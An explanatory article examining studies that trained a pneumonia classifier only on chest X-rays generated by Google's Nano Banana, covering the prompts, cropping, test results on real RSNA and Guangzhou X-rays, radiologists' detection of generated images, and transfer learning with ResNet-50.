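# A pneumonia detector trained only on chest X-rays generated by Google's Nano Banana

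## The experiment and the background needed to follow it

In November 2025 three researchers trained a program to recognise pneumonia, an infection of the lungs, using computer-generated chest X-rays. They made the X-rays with Nano Banana, Google's general-purpose model for generating and editing images from written instructions. Half of the 300 images showed pneumonia and half showed healthy lungs. The program is a classifier, a model that gives each image a score for belonging to a class, in this case pneumonia. The researchers tested it on real patients' X-rays from two public collections: 14,863 X-rays of adults and children from a 2018 competition of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), and 5,856 X-rays of young children from a hospital in Guangzhou, China. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pneumonia image gets a higher score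 than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Recognizing Pneumonia in Real-World Chest X-rays* (Peng, Lam and Qiu, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.923 on the RSNA images and 0.824 on the Guangzhou images.

The 0.923 measures how well the classifier ranks the X-rays, not the share it labels correctly. That share, the accuracy, depends on where someone draws the line between "pneumonia" and "healthy". The researchers trained on 220 of the 300 generated images and held back the other 80. The network had already learned to sort ImageNet, a large set of labelled everyday photographs, and the researchers used the generated X-rays only for fine-tuning, the further training of a model that can already do another task. "Synthetic-only training" thus means only that no real medical image went into the fine-tuning.

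A year later, *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (Peng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment ten times and added the control that the 2025 study lacked, which was to train the same network on the same number of real X-rays. On the RSNA images, training on generated X-rays now gave an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.908 for training on real ones.

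### Authors and publication

Peng and colleagues posted the study on 29 November 2025 as a preprint, a paper that its authors put online themselves. Its title page lists three institutions: the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in the United Arab Emirates, the University of Oxford and Imperial College London. The first author, Jiachuan Peng, and the last, Jianing Qiu, give MBZUAI e-mail addresses, Kyle Lam gives an Imperial one, and no author gives an Oxford one.

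The Oxford connection is clearer in the 2026 study, which lists Peng at both MBZUAI and Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. By then the team had grown to thirteen people, five with an MBZUAI affiliation and four with an Oxford one. Qiu, at MBZUAI, is the only contact. MBZUAI therefore led both papers, with Oxford and Imperial taking part, and it is wrong to call either one "Oxford-led".

The 2026 study has a larger team and covers more than chest X-rays. It also includes CT scans of the kidneys, photographs of the back of the eye and ultrasound images of the carotid artery in the neck, and its new authors include people from an eye institute and a hospital ultrasound department. All three original authors stayed on, with Peng still first and Qiu still last, so the repeat is a useful check by the team on its earlier result but not an independent replication.

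### How pneumonia looks on a chest X-ray

On a chest X-ray, air looks dark because it lets most of the rays through, while bone and fluid look paler because they absorb more of them. Healthy lungs are mostly air, so they appear as two dark areas crossed by the fine pale lines of blood vessels, with the heart as a white shape between them. In pneumonia, fluid and inflammatory cells collect in the lung, and the affected part looks paler than normal.

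Radiologists call any such pale area an opacity, whatever its cause. Consolidation is a narrower term for a region of lung that looks solid because fluid, pus or cells have replaced the air. *DDPM based X-ray Image Synthesizer* (2024) describes the radiologist's task as a search for "infiltrates or white spots in the lungs", but the patterns vary more than that phrase suggests. *Automated Methods for Detection and Classification Pneumonia based on X-Ray Images* (2020) describes three example X-rays that originally came from the Guangzhou collection. The normal one shows clear lungs. One of the pneumonia cases has consolidation confined to a single lobe, which is more typical of bacterial infection. The other has a diffuse "interstitial" pattern across both lungs, a faint haze or mesh in the tissue between the air sacs, which is more typical of viral infection. A classifier that has learned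 to detect only a single dense white patch could do well on the lobar case and miss the diffuse one.

Bleeding, a tumour, a collapsed part of the lung or fluid from a failing heart can also cause a clear opacity, so an opacity alone does not confirm pneumonia. Early pneumonia may barely show on an X-ray. Doctors read the image together with the patient's fever and cough, blood tests and any earlier X-rays, but the classifier uses only the image.

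The researchers counted RSNA images labeled "Lung Opacity" as pneumonia, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 study that some of those opacities may be something else, such as nodules or interstitial changes. The RSNA score is therefore closer to a measure of how well the classifier finds opacities than of how well it finds pneumonia. The two overlap a great deal, but the difference would matter in a hospital.

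### Training, validation and test sets

Such a classifier takes an image's brightness values and outputs a score, which can be read as the model's estimate of the probability that the image belongs to the class. During training, a program feeds the model batches of labelled images, compares each score with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the model may fit its training images almost perfectly but still fail on new ones, because it has effectively memorised the training images or relies on a pattern peculiar to that collection. Researchers therefore divide their images into separate sets.

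The model adjusts its weights using only the training set. Researchers use the validation set to choose among versions of the model, such as those from different points in training. Because they pick the version that happens to do best on that set, its validation score tends to overstate how well it works on new images. They therefore keep a test set unused until they have chosen a version, and they report the test score.

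In their 2025 study, Peng and colleagues split their 300 generated images into 220 for training, 30 for validation and 50 for testing. The version of the classifier that did best on the validation images reached a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.994 on the test images. However, all 50 test images came from the same generator as the training images, and from the same kind of prompt, so the score shows only that the classifier could tell pneumonia images from healthy ones when Nano Banana had made both. Any quirk of the generator that happens to distinguish the two groups would help the classifier on this test but could be useless on a real patient's X-ray.

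The next step, testing the detector on the RSNA and Guangzhou images, is what makes the study interesting. Medical researchers call this external validation, which means testing on data from a different source than the training data. This is unrelated to the validation set of 30 images. Both public collections come already divided into training and test images. The researchers ignored this division and used all the images in each collection as a single test set, which is legitimate because they had used none of them for training.

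Many studies give pneumonia classifiers an easier task. *A Comparative Study of GAN-Based Deep Learning Models for Pneumonia Detection* (2026), for example, divides the Guangzhou images into training, validation and test sets and adds generated pneumonia images to the real ones. Its classifiers are therefore tested on X-rays from the same hospital and age group as the real ones they learned from. Peng and colleagues trained their classifier only on generated X-rays. Its AUROC fell from 0.994 on generated images to 0.923 on the RSNA images and 0.824 on the Guangzhou children. Age may have contributed to the last figure, since the generated X-rays showed adults.

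### Why labelled medical images are scarce

Hospitals take enormous numbers of chest X-rays, but images that researchers may use and that have reliable labels are scarce, which is why researchers might want artificial ones. Peng and colleagues give the usual reasons for this scarcity in their 2026 study: the images are held by separate institutions, privacy rules limit who may share them, and labeling them takes the time of someone with clinical training.

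The Guangzhou collection gives an idea of how much work labeling takes. According to *A Comparative Study of GAN-Based Deep Learning Models for Pneumonia Detection*, two expert physicians reviewed the images and a third checked the labels. Two reviews of each of the 5,856 X-rays come to more than 11,000 readings, not counting the third physician's checks, even though the collection has only two labels and covers one age group.

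Even a large archive can contain few X-rays of rare diseases. ChestX-ray14, a public archive from the US National Institutes of Health, holds 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients. According to *Evaluating the Clinical Realism of Synthetic Chest X-Rays* (2020), most of these images show nothing abnormal, and hernia, the rarest labelled finding, makes up less than one percent. Unusual forms of common diseases are also scarce, as are patients from groups that the contributing hospitals seldom see.

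Synthetic images, which a generative model produces without scanning a patient, are a popular response. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) covers 160 studies from January 2020 to September 2025 that evaluated such images. Of these, 119 used a type of generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images while a second tries to tell them from real ones. Such a generator must learn from X-rays before it can make them, and so must many diffusion models, a newer type that turns random noise into an image step by step. *DDPM based X-ray Image Synthesizer* proposes making up for the shortage of pneumonia X-rays with a diffusion model trained on more than 3,000 of them. A team with that many X-rays can still benefit from more, but this method doesn't help a team that has none.

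Nano Banana removes that obstacle for its users, since Google has already done the training. In the 2025 study, Peng and colleagues argue that clinicians and researchers without specialised technical skills could now obtain training images by asking for them. Google presumably still trained the generator on real X-rays. The researchers suppose that it owes its ability to captioned medical images in the internet material it was trained on. Users no longer have to collect those images, but they also cannot know which ones were used.

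### Nano Banana and its versions

Nano Banana is the name of several models. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes them as image generation and editing models "built on Gemini", Google's main line of general-purpose AI models. None of them is a medical product, and the model that generates chest X-rays can also retouch photographs and design posters.

Google released the first Nano Banana on 26 August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google updates Gemini, adding powerful new AI image model* (2025). Its official name was Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, but it kept the nickname under which Google DeepMind had tested it on LMArena, a website where people compare the output of competing models. Nano Banana Pro followed in November 2025, according to Google's announcement of Nano Banana 2 on 26 February 2026 (Raisinghani, 2026, *Nano Banana 2*). The official name of Nano Banana 2 is Gemini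 3.1 Flash Image (Fortin and Alessio, 2026, *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model*). At the start of July 2026, Abdullahi reported a faster and cheaper variant in *Google Rolls Out Nano Banana 2 Lite for Faster AI Images*. Google began to build Nano Banana 2.1 into its image application Google Pics on 16 November 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*).

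Peng and colleagues don't say in either study which of these models made the X-rays. In the 2025 study they describe it only as "the latest AI model for image generation and editing", which at the end of November 2025 could mean the August model or Nano Banana Pro. In the 2026 study they cite Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 for Nano Banana. This is only weak evidence for the August model, because Google first posted that report in July 2025, before the image model came out.

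Both studies also describe 300 generated chest X-rays split into 220, 30 and 50, and both report an AUROC of 0.994 on the generated test images, with the same margins of error. The team very probably used one set of X-rays twice. If so, the images date from November 2025 at the latest, and the pneumonia results in both papers are for a generator that Google has since replaced more than once. Nano Banana 2.1 is a different model. Its X-rays might well look more realistic, but Peng and colleagues have not tested whether training on them would produce a better classifier.

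## How the 300 X-rays were generated and prepared

### The prompt

Peng, Lam and Qiu (2025) include their Nano Banana prompt in the appendix to *Recognizing Pneumonia in Real-World Chest X-rays*. They asked for ten chest X-rays at a time, either all of "healthy" patients or all of "pneumonia" patients, as individually downloadable files. Every image had to be in portrait format, with the "view focused on the thoracic cavity". The patients had to differ in sex, height, weight ("fat and thin"), age, lung texture and posture. For posture, the researchers suggested tilted heads and bodies, rotation and different arm positions.

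At ten images per request, 300 images take at least 30 requests, 15 for each group. The researchers don't say how many requests they made, so it is unclear whether they kept the first 300 images or selected them from a larger set. A figure caption in the 2026 study mentions "quality checks" on generated images, but Peng and colleagues never describe them. The prompt printed in that study is also shorter than the other paper's, omitting the suggested tilts and rotations and the phrase about the thoracic cavity. Both papers very probably use the same 300 images, so either one printed prompt is incomplete or the team used both prompts at different times.

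Neither version contains any medical description beyond the word "pneumonia", so the disease's appearance in the X-rays depended on how Nano Banana renders that word. The researchers didn't specify which lung the pneumonia should affect, how severe it should be, or whether it should fill one lobe or spread as a haze across both lungs. They also didn't specify the direction of the X-ray beam, although they report that the images include both common views, back to front and front to back. Their prompt for kidney CT scans, in the 2026 study, is far more specific, running to several hundred words and covering where a kidney stone may sit, how bright it should look, and which stone-like dots must not appear in the scans of healthy people.

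Peng and colleagues warn that a short prompt for an ultrasound of neck arteries that mentions only an older age group may lead the model to add unwanted large plaques or severe narrowing, so they told it to avoid them. The pneumonia prompt has no comparable instruction. Nano Banana may have made its pneumonia patients older, thinner or more slumped than its healthy ones, and a classifier would learn to use such a difference as readily as an opacity. The researchers don't report the age, sex or build of the patients in each group, so readers can't check for these differences.

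A smaller concern is that the ten images in each batch have the same label and, because they came from one request, may also look alike, for example in contrast or framing. If the team split the 300 images at random, as the 2026 study implies, images from the same batch probably ended up in both the training set and the test set. That could partly explain why the classifier did almost perfectly on the generated test images.

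### The prompt word as the label

An image generated from a "pneumonia" request counted as pneumonia in training, whatever it showed. Peng and colleagues don't report in either study that a radiologist confirmed the labels first. The method is cheap in large part because it doesn't use expert readings, but without them the labels are correct only if the generator draws what the user asks for.

Generators don't always do so. Schuit, Parra and Besa (2025), in *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*, tested this with RoentGen, which Stanford researchers built specifically to generate chest X-rays. They prompted it with only the name of a finding, such as "Lung Opacity", or with "No" before the name. One radiologist with 13 years of experience and two trainees then judged whether each image matched its label. These readers saw an opacity in only about 27% of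 the images that should have had one, and agreed there was none in about 62% of the images that should have been clear. For real X-rays, the figures were about 42% and 93%.

The poor result on real opacities suggests that image size was part of the problem. The readers saw images 256 pixels square, on which a faint opacity is easy to miss. The rest of the gap seems to come from the generator and affects only certain findings. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), the readers agreed with about 91% of RoentGen's labels.

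RoentGen is a different model from Nano Banana, and a different prompt might have worked better, but the RSNA test depends on lung opacity. General-purpose generators can also miss what the user wants. For *Widely available, general-purpose generative AI applications for radiology education*, Reith, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2026) asked Nano Banana Pro for brain images showing emergencies in children, and a majority of their eight radiologists approved only 4.5% of the results for teaching.

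The best evidence about the accuracy of the labels on the 300 chest X-rays is indirect. The classifier trained on them reached an average AUROC of 0.877 on the real X-rays from RSNA, which it could not have done if most of the labels were wrong. Most of the labels must therefore correspond to some visible feature that X-rays of real pneumonia patients share. A few wrong labels would do limited harm, although each error matters more with only about 110 training images in each group than it would in a large collection.

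### What came out

Some of the images contain realistic details that the researchers had not requested. The healthy examples in the 2025 study include a patient with breast implants and another who has taken only a shallow breath. A third stands slightly tilted, which the researchers had requested. Such images are useful in the healthy group. A shallow breath, for example, makes the lungs smaller and paler at the base, which can look like disease. A classifier trained on such images labeled "healthy" may learn the difference.

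Peng and colleagues concede in the 2025 study that wording alone did not reliably produce the variation in posture and angle that they wanted. Most of the images also extended below the chest, despite the instruction about the thoracic cavity, and they carried Nano Banana's visible watermark. The portrait format may be partly responsible for the extra anatomy, because a chest is roughly as wide as it is tall and a taller frame leaves room for the abdomen.

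### Cutting off the lower 30%

Peng and colleagues dealt with both defects by cutting off the lower 30% of every image, which removed the watermark and brought the view closer to that of an ordinary chest X-ray. They don't explain why they chose 30%. Most of the images extended far enough below the lungs to allow this. In any that ended at the diaphragm, however, the cut would have removed the bottom of the lungs, where pneumonia is common, and might have left the label "pneumonia" on an image that no longer showed any.

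Cutting off the lower 30% probably also reduced distortion when the researchers resized the images to the 224 by 224 pixels that the network takes. They don't give the original dimensions, but if an image was three units wide and four units tall, squeezing it into a square would flatten the patient's chest by a quarter. Without its lower 30%, the same image would be 3 units by 2.8, and the chest would keep nearly its true proportions. The lungs would also take up about 1.4 times as many rows of pixels as they would without the cut.

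In both studies, the researchers trained one version of the classifier on the raw images and another on the cropped ones, then tested both on the real X-rays. Besides AUROC, they report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of flagged X-rays that show pneumonia as the classifier flags more of them. Its chance level is the share of pneumonia cases in the test set, about 0.40 for the RSNA images and 0.73 for the Guangzhou images, so AUPR values from the two collections are not comparable.

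| Study and test images | AUROC, raw | AUROC, cropped | Gain | AUPR, raw | AUPR, cropped | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, RSNA | 0.853 | 0.923 | 0.070 | 0.801 | 0.900 | 0.099 |
| 2026, RSNA | 0.865 | 0.877 | 0.012 | 0.808 | 0.836 | 0.028 |
| 2025, Guangzhou | 0.686 | 0.824 | 0.138 | 0.835 | 0.913 | 0.078 |
| 2026, Guangzhou | 0.643 | 0.792 | 0.149 | 0.814 | 0.902 | 0.088 |

Cropping made a large difference on the Guangzhou images in both studies. In the 2026 study, the classifier trained on raw images ranked about 64 of 100 random pairs correctly, and cropping raised that to 79. On the RSNA images, cropping produced a gain of 0.070 in the 2025 study but only 0.012 in the 2026 repeat. In the 2026 study, the 95% confidence intervals for raw and cropped images do not overlap for Guangzhou (0.588 to 0.697 and 0.747 to 0.837) but overlap almost completely for RSNA (0.839 to 0.891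 and 0.843 to 0.910).

The intervals in the 2025 study were much narrower, and even the RSNA gain looked reliable. Peng and colleagues had calculated them by resampling the test images for a classifier they had already trained and selected. Intervals calculated this way account for chance in which patients are in the test set, but not for chance in training, where the random starting values of newly added layers and the random order of the images can produce a better or worse classifier from the same data.

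That is the most likely reason the RSNA gain nearly disappeared, though this is an inference. The score for raw images hardly changed between the studies, while the score for cropped images fell from 0.923 to 0.877. The classifier trained on cropped images in 2025 may have scored high by chance, and averaging over ten runs removed the advantage. On the Guangzhou images both scores fell by similar amounts, 0.043 for raw images and 0.032 for cropped ones, so the gap between them remained.

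It is less clear why cropping matters so much more for the Guangzhou children. The RSNA test compares normal lungs with lungs that have an opacity, and overall whiteness may be enough to distinguish many of them. A classifier could learn that even from small, flattened lungs. The Guangzhou cases include diffuse patterns that a shrunken image would show poorly. The children's chests also differ in size and proportions from the generated adult chests, which may make the classifier more sensitive to badly framed training images. Peng and colleagues did not test either explanation.

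The researchers also did not test which defect did the damage, the watermark or the framing that included the abdomen. The watermark appeared on both healthy and pneumonia images, so its presence could not have helped the classifier tell them apart. In photographs of the back of the eye, where the watermark lies outside the round image of the eye, they found no significant difference between training on raw and on cropped images. The framing is therefore the more likely cause for the chest X-rays. Settling the question would require training again on X-rays with only the watermark erased and the abdomen kept.

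The researchers also tested how cropping affected the network's features, the numbers it computes before classifying an image. They ran the real X-rays through each version of the network and grouped them by these features with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm that doesn't use the labels. The clusters matched the true labels best when the network had been trained on cropped images. Training on raw images gave no significant improvement over a network trained only on ImageNet.

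That result is compatible with the AUROC of 0.853 or 0.865 that raw images gave on the RSNA test, because the two methods measure different things. K-means groups images by whatever makes them differ most, which could be patient size or film exposure. A weaker signal of disease can still be present in the features, and the classifier's final layers can use it because they were trained on labels.

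### Whether the images look real, and whether that matters

For the 2026 study, Peng and colleagues mixed 50 generated chest X-rays with 50 real ones from the RSNA and Guangzhou collections and showed them to one clinician on a website, without disclosing how many of each there were. The clinician classified 76% of the images correctly as real or generated, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. With one reader and 100 images, the margin of error is roughly eight percentage points either way.

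The test may also have been easier than it looks because the generated patients are adults, so the clinician could have marked every Guangzhou child as real without judging image quality. The researchers don't report how many children were among the 50, or whether the clinician mostly mistook generated images for real ones or the reverse.

A larger study of the same question appeared in the journal *Radiology* in March 2026. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and his colleagues tested 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries on 264 images, half of them real. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, the images came in two sets. One contained 154 X-rays of various parts of the body, half of them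 made with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The other contained 110 chest X-rays, half of them made with RoentGen.

At first the radiologists did not know the purpose of the study. They rated the technical quality of the 154 images and gave diagnoses, and the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Only seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew that some images were artificial, they told them apart from real ones with a mean accuracy of 75% on the GPT-4o set and 70% on the RoentGen set, a difference that could be due to chance. Individual scores on the GPT-4o set ranged from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better than the rest.

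Tordjman says the fakes "often look too perfect", with very smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines, lungs that are too symmetrical and blood vessels that are too uniform. Fractures look unusually clean and often run through only one side of the bone. Hall (2026) reports in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* that the clues radiologists named most often were smooth bones with an even outer layer (47% of cases), uniform grain (35%) and slightly unnatural soft tissue (30%). Dennstädt explains in *Radiologists & AI often fail to detect manipulated X-ray images* that the physics of radiation makes the grain in a real X-ray irregular, and that generators often leave out or distort the fine vessels of the lungs.

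The 75% in this study and the 76% for Nano Banana are close, but they involve different generators, readers and images, and such scores vary widely with the design of the test. In *GazeVaLM* by Wong, Tliba and colleagues (2026), 16 radiologists scored 80% on RoentGen images, even though another radiologist had first removed the obviously unrealistic ones. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*, 182 radiologists recognised 91% of generated X-rays in a test that had only 20 generated images of all kinds. The three readers in Schuit's study, who saw a real and a generated X-ray side by side and could answer "don't know", were right 50.4% of the time when they chose one.

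The closest comparison for Nano Banana is *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used Nano Banana Pro (gemini-3-pro-image-preview) to make chest X-rays with four conditions, including pneumonia. Each prompt gave a real patient's age, sex and findings, so the prompts were more specific than those of Peng and colleagues. Four radiologists recognised 63.5% of the images made from text alone as artificial, but only 37.8% when the model was also given a real, normal chest X-ray to alter. They wrongly called 7.6% of the real X-rays artificial.

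Four out of five images in that test were artificial, far more than a radiologist would expect, so the percentages don't carry over to a hospital. They do suggest that starting from a real X-ray would improve the generated images, because it supplies realistic anatomy, framing and grain, and the model only has to add the disease. The user would then need real X-rays, though only normal ones, and would no longer be training on the purely synthetic images that made the 2025 study interesting.

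None of these tests measures whether an image is useful for training. A radiologist recognises a fake by its smooth ribs or uniform grain, but Nano Banana presumably produces these in both healthy and pneumonia images, so they don't help a classifier tell the two groups apart. If the main difference between the groups is an opacity in the lung, the classifier can learn well enough from artificial-looking images. Shrinking every image to 224 by 224 pixels also removes much of the fine texture that an expert would use to recognise the fakes.

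In the 2025 study, Peng and colleagues propose much the same explanation, hypothesising that training images may not need to be perfect as long as they capture the features of the disease. The *Radiology* study gives this some support. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that its radiologists made the correct diagnosis in about 92% of cases for both generated and real images. The GPT-4o images therefore showed their intended findings clearly, including those that readers could recognise as fake. Schuit's readers, by contrast, could hardly tell the generated X-rays from real ones but often failed to find the opacity given in the label. For training a classifier, a missing opacity is a worse fault than an unrealistic image, because a convincing X-ray with the wrong label teaches the classifier the wrong thing.

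Realism may still matter for diffuse pneumonia, which appears as a fine texture. If a generator smooths out that texture, its pneumonia images will mostly show dense white patches. Peng and colleagues don't report separate scores for lobar and diffuse cases, so it's unclear whether the classifier misses the diffuse ones.

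## How a classifier can learn from 220 images

### The network

Peng, Lam and Qiu used a version of ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, rather than designing a network for X-rays. ResNet-50 is a standard image-recognition network with about 25 million weights. He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced its design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015).

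ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. A filter is a grid of weights. The network lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each brightness value by the weight at that position, adds up the products and moves on to the next patch. A filter with negative weights on the left and positive ones on the right gives a high number wherever a dark area borders a pale area to its right, so it detects one kind of edge. The first layer has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones and can respond to corners, textures and eventually whole shapes. The layers reduce the image from 224 by 224 pixels to 7 by 7 cells, each described by 2,048 numbers. The network averages each of these numbers over all the cells, and a final layer turns the 2,048 averages into scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

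Networks this deep used to be hard to train. Kaiming He and colleagues found that an ordinary network with 34 layers made more errors on ImageNet than one with 18 (28.5% against 27.9%), and did worse even on the images it had trained on. To fix this, they had each block of layers compute only a correction, F(x), and add it to the block's input x, so the output is F(x) + x. If a block has no useful correction to make, F(x) can stay near zero and the input passes through almost unchanged. With this change, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, and networks with 50 or more layers became practical.

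### What the ImageNet photographs supply

The ImageNet training set contains 1.28 million photographs but no medical images, according to *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?* (Kršul, Vičević and colleagues, 2026). It is still useful for X-rays because a filter that responds to the edge of a table leg also responds to the edge of a rib. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) explains, for dental X-rays, that the early layers of a convolutional network learn general edge and texture patterns.

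During fine-tuning, the classifier therefore only has to learn which combinations of existing features go with pneumonia. Without the earlier training on photographs, it would have to learn 25 million weights from 220 X-rays, more than 100,000 for each image. Many settings of those weights would fit the training images perfectly, but most of them would classify new images poorly.

*Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) has the closest test of this. It trained ResNet-50 on 1% of its RSNA training images, about 250 real X-rays, and averaged five runs. The network reached an AUROC of 0.831 starting from ImageNet weights and 0.719 starting from random weights. With all 25,184 training images, the scores were much closer, at 0.908 and 0.885. When the researchers kept the starting weights fixed and trained only one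 new layer on the same 250 or so X-rays, the network reached 0.828 with ImageNet weights, nearly as high as when all the weights were trained, and 0.550 with random weights, little better than chance.

These scores can't be compared directly with the 0.923 that Peng and colleagues obtained. Peng and colleagues left out X-rays that were abnormal but showed no opacity, which are harder to tell from pneumonia than healthy lungs are. Zhang and colleagues presumably included them, since they used nearly 30,000 RSNA images, about twice as many. Still, the comparison between starting points suggests that a classifier trained from scratch on 220 X-rays would probably beat chance but be too weak to be of much use.

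Kršul and colleagues found an even larger gap on chest CT scans, with roughly 660 training images in four classes. Over ten runs, ResNet-50 achieved a mean F1 score of 0.913 when it started from ImageNet weights and 0.516 when it started from random ones. Missed cases and false alarms both lower the F1 score, and a perfect score is 1.

ImageNet weights appear to help medical classifiers more when training images are scarce. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, found little benefit on two large medical tasks and attributed part of it to the general scale of the weights, which gives training a good starting point whatever the filters detect. Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, largely resolved the disagreement over ImageNet's value in medicine by varying the amount of data. On 224,316 chest X-rays, ImageNet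 weights raised ResNet-50's AUROC only from 0.796 to 0.800. On 3,662 retinal photographs, they raised its agreement with the correct severity grades from 0.845 to 0.888. Random weights with the same average and spread gave only 0.848, so nearly all the benefit there came from the filters themselves. Peng and colleagues used less than a tenth as many images.

### The training recipe

Peng and colleagues shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, the size of the ImageNet training crops, and rescaled the brightness values using ImageNet's mean and standard deviation to put the X-rays in the numerical range the filters were trained on. They then attached a head, a small two-layer network that turns ResNet-50's features into a pneumonia score. Only the head has to start from random weights.

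They don't give the head's size, but such heads are usually tiny compared with the rest of the network. In *Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification via Deep Learning* (2022), 264,078 of a ResNet-50 classifier's 23.8 million weights were trainable. Peng and colleagues appear to have adjusted the whole network, not just the head, since they describe fine-tuning "the network" and later compare its features with those of an untuned one. Adjusting everything tends to help when there is more data. In *Pediatric Pneumonia Detection from Chest X-Rays* (2026), it improved results by about 5% on average over leaving the ImageNet layers fixed. Zhang and colleagues found that it makes hardly any difference with about 250 images.

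The researchers don't name their loss function, the formula that measures how wrong a score is. The usual choice for this kind of task is binary cross-entropy, which *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (2023) also uses:

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a pneumonia image and 0 for a healthy one, and p is the classifier's estimated probability of pneumonia. For a pneumonia image, the loss is −ln p, which is about 0.22 when p is 0.8 and about 2.30, ten times as much, when p is 0.1. The training program works out how each weight affects the loss and moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

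The learning rate controls the size of these moves. Peng and colleagues fixed it at 5×10⁻⁵, half the rate that both Zhang and Kršul used to fine-tune ResNet-50 on X-rays. A low rate is sensible because the head starts with random weights and makes large errors. Large corrections could ruin the ImageNet filters before the head has learned anything. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues trained only the head for the first 200 steps.

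Training lasted 20 epochs, or 20 passes through the 220 images. The researchers don't state how many images the program processed at a time. If it used batches of 32, as in Kršul's experiments, the network was adjusted only 140 times, so it had little opportunity to change much from its starting state.

A network can still memorise so few images over twenty passes. *Study and development of a Computer-Aided Diagnosis system* (2018) describes a network that reached 100% accuracy on its training X-rays while its validation accuracy did not improve. Randomly altering the images reduced the problem, because the network no longer received the same picture twice. Peng and colleagues also altered their training images at random, by cropping, rotating and mirroring them and by applying affine transformations, which shift, stretch or slant a picture. Over the twenty passes, their network received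 4,400 slightly different versions of its 220 X-rays.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how strong the alterations were, but for a different stage of training they used crops that kept at least 60% of the image, rotations of up to 20 degrees and shifts of up to a tenth of the image's width or height. Changes like these may have made up for some of the variety in posture that the prompt failed to produce, since a rotated X-ray looks much like an X-ray of a leaning patient. They can't add a form of pneumonia that Nano Banana never generated. Random cropping also carries a small risk of removing the diseased part of a lung, as does cutting off the lower 30%.

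### Hearts on the wrong side

Mirroring an X-ray from left to right makes the heart appear on the patient's right side, which is a serious error in a hospital. Radiopaedia's *Spurious dextrocardia* describes a man who appeared to have dextrocardia, a heart on the right, because his X-ray was saved back to front with the side marker in the wrong place. Only his earlier X-rays revealed the mistake.

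This matters much less for detecting pneumonia, which can affect either lung, so an X-ray's label is still correct after mirroring. The classifier also learns to detect disease on both sides, even if Nano Banana drew it more often on one. ImageNet training used mirrored photographs too, so the filters had already adapted to them. Another practical reason for flipping, given in *COVID-19 Classification of X-ray Images Using Deep Neural Networks* (2020), is that collections don't always record whether an X-ray was taken from the front or the back.

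Flipping the training images probably hurts the classifier slightly. A large pale area low on the patient's left is usually the heart, while the same area on the right is suspicious, and a network trained on mirrored images can't use that difference. Peng and colleagues did not train a version without flips, so the size of the effect is unknown. Flipping would be a bad choice for a classifier meant to detect dextrocardia.

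### Choosing the final model without real X-rays

Peng and colleagues chose the final version of the classifier by its performance on the 30 generated validation images alone. This makes the tests on real X-rays from RSNA and Guangzhou more convincing, because the researchers did not pick the version that happened to do best on them.

However, thirty images give only a rough measure of performance. If half showed pneumonia, they form only 225 pairs of one pneumonia and one healthy image, and several versions of the classifier may have ranked all or nearly all of these pairs correctly. Those versions would have almost the same validation score, although they might differ considerably on real patients. The version with the highest score could also be one that has adapted too closely to Nano Banana's style.

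Real X-rays may also have influenced the result through the decision to crop the training images. The best-known score, 0.923, belongs to the classifier trained on cropped images, and the researchers don't say whether they decided to crop before or after seeing how the classifier trained on raw images performed on real X-rays. They had good reasons to crop in any case, but a team that chooses how to prepare its images by comparing test scores is letting the test set influence the classifier, even if the classifier never trains on it.

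### From 0.994 to 0.923 and 0.824

If 25 of the 50 generated test images showed pneumonia, an AUROC of 0.994 means the classifier misordered about four of the 625 possible pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without. It misordered about 8 in every 100 such pairs of RSNA X-rays and about 18 in every 100 pairs of Guangzhou X-rays.

Such a drop comes from what researchers call domain shift, a difference between the images a model learned from and the images it has to classify. Here the images differed in grain, contrast and framing, the patients differed in age, and the pneumonia may have looked different too. Because these changed together, the scores alone aren't enough to work out how much each one contributed.

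Domain shift is also common between collections of real X-rays. The tuberculosis classifier in *Few-Shot Cross-Dataset Adaptation for Tuberculosis Detection Using DenseNet* (2026) performed poorly on a second collection, but reached 98.36% accuracy after the researchers fine-tuned it on 75 images per class from that collection. The drop from 0.994 to 0.923 is therefore not by itself evidence that generated images are bad for training. Peng and colleagues later trained a classifier the same way on real X-rays from another source, and it also fell well short of perfect on the RSNA images.

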